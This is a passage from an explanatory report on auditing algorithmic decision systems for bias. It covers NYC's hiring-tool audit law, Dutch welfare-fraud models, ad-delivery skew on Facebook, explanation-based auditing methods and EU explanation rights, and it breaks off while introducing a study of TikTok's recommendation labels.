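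The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so these are contracted audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

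Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, rate and impact ratio. It also gives the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although federal law against discrimination still applies. The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, a form of bias that a Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for.

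### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, or might have decided that its managers give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have sent its notices by email, or put its audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

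Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

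Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection of audits, and the results were less favorable. They found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and in 53 percent of them at least one ratio was below 0.8. Their paper, *Auditing the Audits*, has the same main title as the simulation study of Twitter feeds but is a different work.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios in the earlier study came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one. Chance will also produce some low ratios in small groups. Gerchick and colleagues found no ratios below 0.8 in comparisons by sex alone, where the groups are usually largest.

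Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must publish its numbers and explain the exclusion. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this removed 20 percent of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion prevents false alarms, but readers then have to use the selection rates to spot any bias against these groups.

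Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem, and it affected 83 percent of the audits in the larger collection. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.90, but also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 90 / 600, or 15 percent, and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8.

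This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Even so, an audit that reports 0.90 without mentioning the missing applicants makes its result seem far more certain than it is.

About one in six audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated the scores at random, so the results of those audits gave no information about how the tool treats people.

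### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had examined the audits that 32 companies posted and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

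The agency relied on complaints to decide where to look, but applicants often have no way of knowing that a tool has assessed them. Those who did try to complain might not have got through, since 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More inspections would help with missing or faulty reports, but even a report that meets the requirements may not reveal an employer's bias.

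### One result for many employers

Employers that use the same tool may combine their records and rely on a single audit. This gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide one employer's bias. In this invented example, ten employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine employers | 200 of 1,000 | 190 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
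| The tenth employer | 200 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 | 0.45 |
| All ten together | 2,000 of 10,000 | 1,800 of 10,000 | 0.90 |

The tenth employer can publish the combined ratio of 0.90, even though it selects women at less than half the rate at which it selects men. Results from the same tool can differ this much because employers attract different applicants and choose their own cut-off scores.

Pooling data across employers can also make fair employers look biased. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to one employer, which selects half of each group, and 200 men and 800 women apply to another, which selects a tenth of each group. Together they select 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The women's selection rate is 0.43 times the men's because more women than men applied to the more selective employer.

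The rules require an employer that has already used the tool to contribute its own records before it relies on a pooled audit. They don't require the summary to show how much of the data came from that employer, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to repeat results from the same analysis. Publishing each employer's rates beside the pooled ones would solve this, though some employers' samples would be small.

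### Changing one applicant's traits

Even an accurate ratio for a single employer can't tell a rejected applicant whether her sex affected the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses the counterfactual test for that, changing each applicant's protected traits to those of the favoured group and measuring how far the score moves. The shift is

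shift = original score − score with the traits changed.

A negative shift means that the traits lowered the score. The auditor flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, the auditor would flag a rise from 48 to 52 but not one from 20 to 35, because the second applicant would be rejected either way. The test takes two queries per applicant and needs no access to the model's internals.

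Barach tried it on a model trained on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. The model gave one person a score of 28.1 and rejected them, but would have given them 66.3 with the traits changed. The explanation, which comes from a simplified linear model, attributed 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 of the 38.1 points, so the explanation can leave out much of the effect that the test measures in the audited model.

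The model's impact ratio for women was 0.078. When Barach reversed every decision that the test flagged, the ratio rose to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The test left education and working hours unchanged because they count as merit, but both correlate with sex and so act as proxies for it.

Because the test can miss proxies in this way, passing it is only weak evidence that a decision is fair, although a flag is good evidence of bias. Barach also trained the audited model directly on the protected traits. A commercial vendor would probably avoid doing that, so the test may find much less bias in practice.

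### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

A welfare claimant usually can't submit a second application to see what changes, and may not know that a score exists. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports got around this in Rotterdam by obtaining the scoring model and its training data after freedom-of-information requests. The city had used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and people with high scores could face an investigation. Lighthouse Reports published its findings with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

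The journalists could use the model to compare the scores of different groups and change one trait at a time. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. Language skill can act as a proxy for ethnicity, so leaving ethnicity out of the model did not remove the risk of ethnic bias.

The training data revealed problems that querying the model could not have revealed. The data came from 12,707 past investigations, very few of which concerned young people, so the model had little basis for judging young people. The data also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, so a model trained on it might be good at finding people who struggle with forms but poor at finding fraud.

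Some of the 315 inputs came from caseworkers' written comments. The city encoded some of these comments only as present or absent, so a note that someone was eager to find work could have the same effect as a note that they were not. An auditor with only the scores might have found that comments mattered, but would have struggled to find out why.

Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism, so the journalists' findings came too late for the people it had ranked.

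### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a model called Smart Check, which assessed new welfare applications. It used 15 inputs and left out gender and nationality. The city tested the model for bias before using it, and consulted experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city withheld the personal data for privacy reasons, but ran the journalists' code on it and gave them the combined results. Casper and colleagues recommend this method, called remote execution.

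In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than other people. The developers reweighted the training data, making some cases count more than others, and the difference largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project.

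An auditor who had seen only the tests on past cases would probably have approved the model. But a model that is fair on past cases may still be unfair to new applicants, who may differ from the people in the old records. Access to the pilot's results was therefore more useful than access to the model alone. The pilot also gave the city a reason to stop before a full launch, a safeguard that welfare recipients in Rotterdam did not have.

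Both cities had incomplete ground truth, because a city normally learns whether a suspicion was right only by investigating. If a model misses fraud in one group, that fraud may never appear in the records.

### Who sees an advertisement

Advertising can introduce bias before anyone applies for a job. The advertiser chooses a target audience, such as adults in Chicago. The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. If 70 percent of the people who see a job advertisement are men, the cause may be the advertiser's targeting or the platform's delivery. Men may also have been online more that day, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach women.

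An auditor can separate these causes by buying paired advertisements, which have the same target audience, budget and schedule and differ only in content. Suppose each advertisement reaches 5,000 people, and women are 40 percent of those who see the first and 50 percent of those who see the second. The standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, so the 10-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The advertiser's targeting can't explain the gap either, because it was the same for both.

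In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues used this method on Facebook. Their advertisements for lumber jobs and supermarket cashier jobs had the same targeting, but the lumber advertisements reached audiences that were up to 90 percent male, and the cashier advertisements reached audiences that were up to 85 percent female. Facebook did not report the race of the people reached, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences in which a person's location revealed their race. They then swapped the locations to check that geography was not causing the result.

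To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, they also made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but Facebook's software could still recognise the content. The audiences remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's automated reading of the images was enough to cause the difference.

However, a lumber job and a cashier job may require different skills, so a platform could argue that it was showing each job to the people best qualified for it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this objection in a 2021 audit by pairing jobs that had similar requirements but different workforces. For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. On Facebook, the audiences differed by gender in ways that qualifications could not justify. They found no such difference on LinkedIn, which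 suggests that the skew is not an inevitable result of who uses social media.

### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in housing advertising. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop offering a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements, and later extended the change to job and credit advertisements.

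The new system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement, given the advertiser's targeting, with those who saw it. If women make up half the eligible audience but receive 38 percent of the views, the difference, which the settlement calls variance, is 12 percent. The system then adjusts Meta's bids in the auctions for advertising space to make the two audiences more similar. By the end of 2023, variance had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of the housing advertisements measured by sex, and for 81 percent of those measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

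The two sides agreed that Guidehouse, a consultancy, would check whether Meta met these targets, and Meta had to give the firm the information it needed. This arrangement was stronger than the platform audits under the DSA in two respects. Meta did not choose its reviewer alone, and the reviewer had a numerical standard that Meta had not set alone.

Imana, Shen and colleagues evaluated the settlement from outside in 2025 and pointed out that its targets count views rather than the number of people reached. If 500 men see a housing advertisement once each and 100 women see it five times each, the views are evenly divided, but the advertisement has reached five times as many men. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women.

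When the researchers bought real advertisements to test the system, they found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. This side effect was avoidable, since they designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Guidehouse could confirm that Meta met the agreed targets without considering whether better targets existed.

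The system also measures variance against the eligible audience that the advertiser's targeting produces. If that audience is 80 percent men, a delivered audience that is 80 percent men has no variance. An auditor therefore has to examine targeting separately from delivery.

The court's oversight was scheduled to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or let Guidehouse check whether it does. Outsiders can still buy paired advertisements, but they can't see the delivery records that Guidehouse could use.

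## How explanations help an auditor find bias

A gap in selection rates shows that two groups fare differently, but not which inputs produced the difference. Explanations of individual decisions can point to those inputs and sometimes replace hundreds of queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries different kinds of explanation save an auditor.

### Testing whether a feature matters

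Yadav and colleagues imagine a company that keeps its model secret but answers an auditor's queries. The auditor wants to know whether one feature, such as postcode, can change the model's decisions. The audit repeats three steps:

1. The auditor sends the company a case, which can be real or invented.
2. The company returns the model's decision and an explanation of it.
3. The auditor either stops and answers yes or no, or chooses another case.

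The auditor tests the model's feature sensitivity. If two loan applications differ only in postcode and the model approves one but refuses the other, postcode matters for that pair. The model's sensitivity to postcode is the share of all pairs that differ only in postcode for which the model makes different decisions.

A successful auditor must always answer no if the share is zero, and must answer yes with high probability if the share is above a threshold chosen beforehand. Either answer is acceptable for shares in between, because a limited number of queries can't reliably distinguish a very rare effect from no effect.

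The simplest method is to test random pairs of inputs that differ only in one attribute, such as postcode. This works on any model and needs no explanations. Suppose postcode changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs. The chance that an auditor misses this in n random pairs is 0.99ⁿ, so the auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries, to find the effect with 95 percent confidence. If postcode changed the decision in only 0.1 percent of pairs, the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs.

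### One explanation for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and approves the case if the total is above a cut-off. Yadav and colleagues prove that an auditor of such a model needs only one counterfactual explanation, provided it gives the nearest case with the opposite decision.

Suppose a lender's model has weights of 3 on income, 0 on age and −4 on a postcode index, with no constant term, and approves anyone who scores above zero. Income is in tens of thousands of euros and age is in decades. A 20-year-old who earns €10,000 and lives in an area with an index of 2 is the point (1, 2, 2). The score is

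3 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 4 × 2 = −5,

so the model refuses the application.

The shortest route from any point to the boundary of a linear model runs in the direction of the weights. To find how far to go, divide the score by the sum of the squared weights, which is 9 + 0 + 16 = 25. This gives −5 / 25 = −0.2. Subtracting −0.2 times the weights from the applicant's values gives

(1, 2, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 0, −4) = (1.6, 2, 1.2).

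This point scores 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so it lies on the boundary, and a tiny step further in the same direction would get the application approved. The explanation shows that the applicant would have needed an income of just over €16,000 and a postcode index just under 1.2, with age unchanged at 2. Because a linear model uses the same weights for every applicant, the auditor can conclude that postcode matters and age does not for all of them.

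From the changes of 0.6, 0 and −0.8, the auditor can work out the ratio between the weights but not their size or any constant term. That is enough to tell whether a feature matters, so the auditor does not have to reconstruct the whole model.

A single explanation doesn't show how often a feature changes decisions, though. If the weight on age were 0.001 instead of zero, the nearest approved case would differ in age by less than a day. The auditor would correctly answer that age matters, even though age would change almost nobody's decision. To measure how many people it affects, the auditor still needs a sample of applicants.

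### What the one-query result assumes

The proof assumes the company tells the truth. If the company uses a different model to answer all the auditor's queries, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. If it gives true decisions but false explanations, the auditor can check part of a counterfactual by submitting the altered case to see whether the decision changes. It is harder to check that no closer case would also have changed the decision. The auditor can sample cases between the original and the supposed nearest one, but might miss a closer case.

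The proof also assumes that the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses. Suppose the lender adds a rule that refuses everyone over 60. The 20-year-old's explanation would stay the same, with age unchanged, and an auditor who believed the model was linear would wrongly conclude that age never matters. For more complicated models, the auditor needs explanations from different kinds of applicant. Ajarra and Basu prove a related limit for audits that compare groups. Even an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers needs more queries as the set of rules the model might follow becomes more complex.

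The auditor and the company must agree on the explanation method, including how to measure distance. If the lender recorded income in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands, the nearest approved case would have only about €93 more income and an index of about 0.76. The model would make the same decisions, but postcode would seem to account for nearly all of the rejection. Age would still be unchanged in the nearest approved case, correctly showing that it has no weight.

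Explanations designed for applicants may not suit auditors. A lender might suggest only changes that an applicant can realistically make, and so not mention the postcode. It would then tell the applicant to earn about €26,700, and the auditor would not learn whether the postcode affected the decision.

A single query can also require a lot of computation. Finding the nearest case takes one line of arithmetic for a linear model, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty varies greatly between types of model and is unknown for many. A company may therefore supply an approximate answer, which the proof does not cover.

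### Rules and decision paths

An anchor explanation gives a rule that covers the case and similar ones. For the 20-year-old, the rule might be that the model rejects anyone with an income below €15,000 and a postcode index above 1.5. The auditor can then invent as many applicants as needed within those limits and know the model's decision on each without querying it.

In the worst case, the anchor covers only applicants whose values are all the same multiple of the original ones, such as (2, 4, 4). Because the lender's model has no constant term, doubling every value doubles the score from −5 to −10 and can't change the decision. The auditor could have worked that out already, so even a true explanation can provide no new information.

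Anchors that were more typical helped the auditor. Yadav and colleagues trained linear models on three public datasets and estimated the weights using up to 30 extra cases from each anchor. On census data about income, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without them, using less than half as many queries.

Anchors are a poor choice if the company may be lying about them. An auditor would need about 18,400 cases to estimate, to within 1 percentage point and with 95 percent confidence, what share of cases inside a single anchor get the stated decision. This figure comes from the statistical bound that Yadav and colleagues use. Testing 299 random pairs would be much less work.

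For a decision tree, a model that asks a series of questions, the explanation can be the decision path. The auditor looks for the feature on that path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes one of the values on the path so that the next case takes a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

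| Data and feature tested | Questions and outcomes in the tree | Questions about the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

The method stops as soon as the feature appears on a path. Larger trees usually tested the feature in more places, so they did not always take longer to audit. But a tree can test gender and reach the same decision either way, so an auditor should confirm the result with a pair of cases that differ only in gender.

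### Feature sensitivity and group bias

A model can be insensitive to a trait and still produce a large gap between groups. Suppose everyone who applies to the lender earns €20,000, so the model approves people in areas with an index of 1 and refuses those in areas with an index of 2. Changing an applicant's age would never change the decision. But if 70 of 100 applicants under 40 live in areas with an index of 1, compared with 40 of 100 older applicants, the model approves 70 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older one, an impact ratio of 0.57.

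A hiring tool can also favor applicants by gender without producing a gap in overall selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for each of two jobs, one in a warehouse and one in an office. The tool adds points for men who apply to the warehouse and for women who apply to the office. It selects 30 men and 10 women for the warehouse, and 10 men and 30 women for the office. Each group has an overall selection rate of 20 percent, so the demographic parity gap is zero. But changing the gender on an application could easily change the decision.

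Finding one of these problems does not rule out the other, because feature sensitivity depends only on the model, while a group gap also depends on who applies. For example, if older people moved into areas with an index of 1, the lender's group gap would shrink even if its model stayed the same.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, proposed a test for differences that equal outcomes can hide. It has three steps:

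1. Calculate a feature attribution for each person.
2. Train a second model to guess each person's group from these attributions alone.
3. Check the guesses on people the second model has not seen. If they are better than chance, find out which attributions it relied on.

Like Ferrara's method, Mougan and colleagues' test can reveal differences between groups that cancel out in the totals. In one of their examples, a model adds two features. One group has high values on the first and low values on the second, and the other group has the reverse. The auditor doesn't need a record of who was qualified but must know the group of each person in the sample.

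Mougan and colleagues call such a difference unequal treatment, which goes too far, because the model in their example applies the same formula to everyone. If men had more experience and women had better test scores, a tool that fairly rewarded both would also fail their test. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets a better condition, that explanations should not differ by group among people who have the same task-relevant features. Someone still has to decide which features are relevant, and a lender and a regulator may disagree about whether postcode is.

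### From a gap to a cause and a remedy

In the example of older loan applicants, the outcome figures give a ratio of 0.57 but don't show its cause. An explanation of one older applicant's refusal would show that a lower postcode index would have led to approval, which gives the auditor a possible cause. The auditor can test it by changing only the postcode on other refused applications.

The auditor can then check whether postcode is a proxy for age. In the example, 60 percent of older applicants and 30 percent of younger ones live in areas with an index of 2, so postcode carries some information about age. Features that reveal little about a protected trait on their own may reveal a lot in combination. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) therefore defines a proxy as any set of features from which some function can estimate the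 protected trait.

That definition suggests a way to look for proxies when a hiring tool does not receive gender as an input. The auditor trains a separate classifier to predict gender from the other features, then applies it to rejected applications and to the same applications with the smallest changes that would have got them accepted. Suppose it classifies 90 of 100 rejected women as women, but only 50 of them after the changes. The changes also make the applications look more like men's, so the tool probably relies on proxies for gender.

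Counterfactuals can also provide a new measure of bias. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes "burden", the average distance between a group's refused applicants and the nearest versions of them that would be approved. If a lender refuses 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women, but the average distance is 0.5 for the refused men and 1.5 for the refused women, the women would have to change three times as much, on average, to get a loan. An auditor who has ground truth can restrict the average to people the lender wrongly refused. Burden depends on the choice of units, as in the income example, so an auditor should check whether the result holds with other reasonable units.

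A possible cause also suggests a remedy. The lender could drop the postcode index, and in the invented example this would close the gap completely, because all the applicants have the same income. The auditor would then need past loan records to see how much worse the model had become at predicting repayment. Without an explanation, the lender might lower the cut-off for older people, which would change the approval rates, but the model would still rely on postcode.

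### Flagging biased predictions in hate-speech detection

Real classifiers rarely have three features and known weights. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of common feature attribution methods on language models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Each variant gives every word in a comment a score.

Researchers examined the scores that attribution methods gave to words that identify a group by race, gender or religion. As an independent measure of bias, they replaced those words with words for another group and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. If an attribution method works, it should give the identity word a strong score in the comments where swapping it changes the probability a lot.

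The best methods did this well. In tests for racial bias on BERT, a small language model, the correlation between the two measures reached 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The method with that result was a form of occlusion, which hides each word in turn and records how much the prediction changes. The worst methods scored 0.06. On Qwen3-4B, a larger model, the best correlation was 0.32 and the worst was 0.02.

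A correlation of 0.32 is modest, but it was enough to help separate more biased predictions from less biased ones. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen's predictions and flagged the half in which a gradient-based method gave racial words the strongest scores. Swapping the group changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points among the flagged predictions and 0.09 points among the rest. When they prompted Qwen to assess whether bias had influenced its answers, it labelled only 86 of the 4,000 as influenced, and those answers were less biased than the others on average.

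The attributions did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues used attribution methods to rank seven versions of BERT and four versions of Qwen by how strongly each relied on identity words, including versions that they had tried to make less biased. None of the methods consistently ranked the models as well as a simple swap test on a separate sample of comments. Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change the attributions, so a low score may not mean the same thing in different models.

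An auditor comparing two vendors' moderation tools should swap the identity words and measure how the output changes. This is often the better test for a single tool too, since it needs only a few queries per comment, while occlusion needs one for every word and gradient methods need access to the model's internals. Attributions are more useful when the auditor does not have a full list of words to swap. When Wang and colleagues scored only a handful of pronouns, instead of 222 words for each gender, attribution methods detected gender bias almost as well.

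The success in flagging predictions concerns feature sensitivity. Wang and colleagues also used attributions to predict which models would have the largest gaps in error rates between groups, but did no better than chance. Measuring those gaps on a separate sample of comments did not predict them either, so small samples may be part of the problem.

Attributions can also help developers fix a model. Wang and colleagues penalised models during training for relying on identity words, which consistently reduced the gaps between groups in how often the models missed toxic comments. But some attribution methods became worse at detecting the remaining bias, especially attention-based ones when the developers had used attention scores in training. An auditor should therefore ask which method the developers used and choose a different one.

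### Explaining a system from its recorded outputs

An outside auditor of a recommender system often has only a record of what it showed people. SHAP and LIME, the two most widely used attribution methods, can't work from such a record because they have to query the system on many altered versions of a case. The default is 500 versions for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

The usual way round this is to train a mimic, a model that imitates the recorded outputs, and explain the mimic instead. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose a method that works from the records directly. It learns how much each feature value should change a prediction of the system's output:

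predicted output = F(starting value + sum of the scores of the known features),

where F turns the total into a probability if the output is a yes/no decision. While fitting the scores, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of features, so that the remaining scores still give a reasonable estimate.

Suppose an auditor wants to predict which of two products a shopping site will rank higher. The starting value is 0, which F converts to 50 percent. One product is the site's own brand, which adds 1.5, and has fewer reviews, which subtracts 0.5. F converts the total of 1.0 to a probability of about 73 percent. Brand has the larger score, so it matters more than reviews for that pair.

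Rawal and colleagues tried the method on data from a 2021 investigation of Amazon by the newsroom The Markup. The journalists had collected the first and second products in Amazon's search results and trained a mimic to predict which came first. Rawal and colleagues trained four more. All five predicted the order correctly in 69 to 72 percent of cases. In all five, being an Amazon brand mattered most, but the ranking of the other factors varied. Amazon could dispute any finding about those other factors by pointing to another mimic that was about as accurate.

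Rule of Thumb also put Amazon's own brands first, and it gave high importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the mimics had not revealed. This suggests that Amazon may favour other companies' products when it sells them itself.

Rawal and colleagues present their method as an alternative to mimics, but it also fits a simple model to the system's outputs. Its advantage is that it explains the records in one step, whereas the usual approach approximates the system with a mimic and then approximates the mimic. A company could still argue that a different formula would have produced different scores.

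The scores also measure how well a trait helps to predict the system's decisions, not whether it causes them. Amazon may rank products that it sells itself higher because they arrive sooner, but if delivery time is missing from the data, the scores may credit the seller instead. In the lending example, age would get some of the credit for refusals because it helps to predict them whenever the method hides the postcode. An auditor looking for group bias may welcome this, and can add traits that the system never received. Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation to their analysis of a résumé filter built on a language model from OpenAI, and found that these had negligible importance.

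The method suits audits in which the records include what the system passed over as well as what it chose:

| Audit | What the auditor would predict | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's search results | Which of two products ranks higher | Scraped results with details of each product |
| A social media feed | Which posts the personalized feed shows | Donated feeds, plus the chronological feed as a list of available posts |
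| Job advertisements | Which eligible users see an advertisement | The platform's exposure records, including eligible users who did not see it |

It could also help regulators. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems, but normally doesn't let them submit new data. Under EU competition rules for large platforms, a regulator doesn't always have to prove what caused a platform to favour its own products, so evidence from prediction may carry more weight there than in a discrimination case.

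Because the method adds up a separate score for each feature, it can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. In the example of warehouse and office jobs, knowing an applicant's gender without knowing the job does not help predict selection, so the method would give gender a score of zero. An auditor who suspected the problem could add "woman applying to the warehouse" as a feature. An auditor who could query the tool would find the effect by changing the gender on a few hundred applications.

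## When explanations are weak evidence

An explanation can save an auditor many queries if it is true and the auditor knows how the company produced it. Auditors often have to work with less reliable explanations, such as those a company wrote for its users or customers because a law required them.

### Explanations that the law requires

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria that determine what users see and why some matter more than others. The description is the same for every user. As Solarova and colleagues note, "plain and intelligible language" and "most significant" have no agreed definition, so platforms and auditors work out their own. A platform could write that its feed depends on "your activity, your location and what is popular", which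 would be true of almost any feed and would give an auditor little to test.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions it makes about them solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that since a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

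The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main ruling on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that contradicted the decision by showing very good credit standing. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

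An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check whether the other information was accurate.

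The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be clear enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one she received, the agency has to explain the difference.

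Companies can't refuse requests for an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An auditor would usually want the formula and other people's scores, so this confidential material may be better audit evidence than the explanation the customer receives.

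Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from organisations, such as employers and banks, that use high-risk AI systems. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

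It is unclear when people can start using this right. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until 2 December 2027.

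### From one refusal to a pattern

Even an accurate explanation of one decision can't show how a system treats a group. Suppose a lender requires women to earn €4,000 more than men for the same loan. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with an income of €34,000, and a rejected man that he would have got it with €30,000. Both explanations are true, and neither mentions gender. The woman has no reason to suspect discrimination unless she learns what the lender told the man.

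A consumer group that collected 100 such letters from women and 100 from men could notice the difference. It would have to compare people who had similar debts and had asked for similar loans, since larger debts or a larger loan could justify a higher income requirement. The lender would also have to use the same explanation method for everyone. If it told some people how much more to earn and others how much less to borrow, the letters would be hard to compare.

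The letters would still come only from people who were refused and chose to ask why. They could show a difference in the income requirement, but not the approval rate for women or men. A regulator could get a better sample by requesting explanations for a random selection of all applicants, and their gender where the lender knows it. The Vienna expert's list of scores would have provided a little of this broader evidence, though its purpose was to check one customer's explanation.

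### TikTok's inaccurate labels

Pooling explanations is of little use if they are false. TikTok attaches labels to some videos to explain why it recommended them. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these labels with automated sock-puppet accounts. Because they controlled the accounts, they could compare what each one had done with the reasons TikTok gave.

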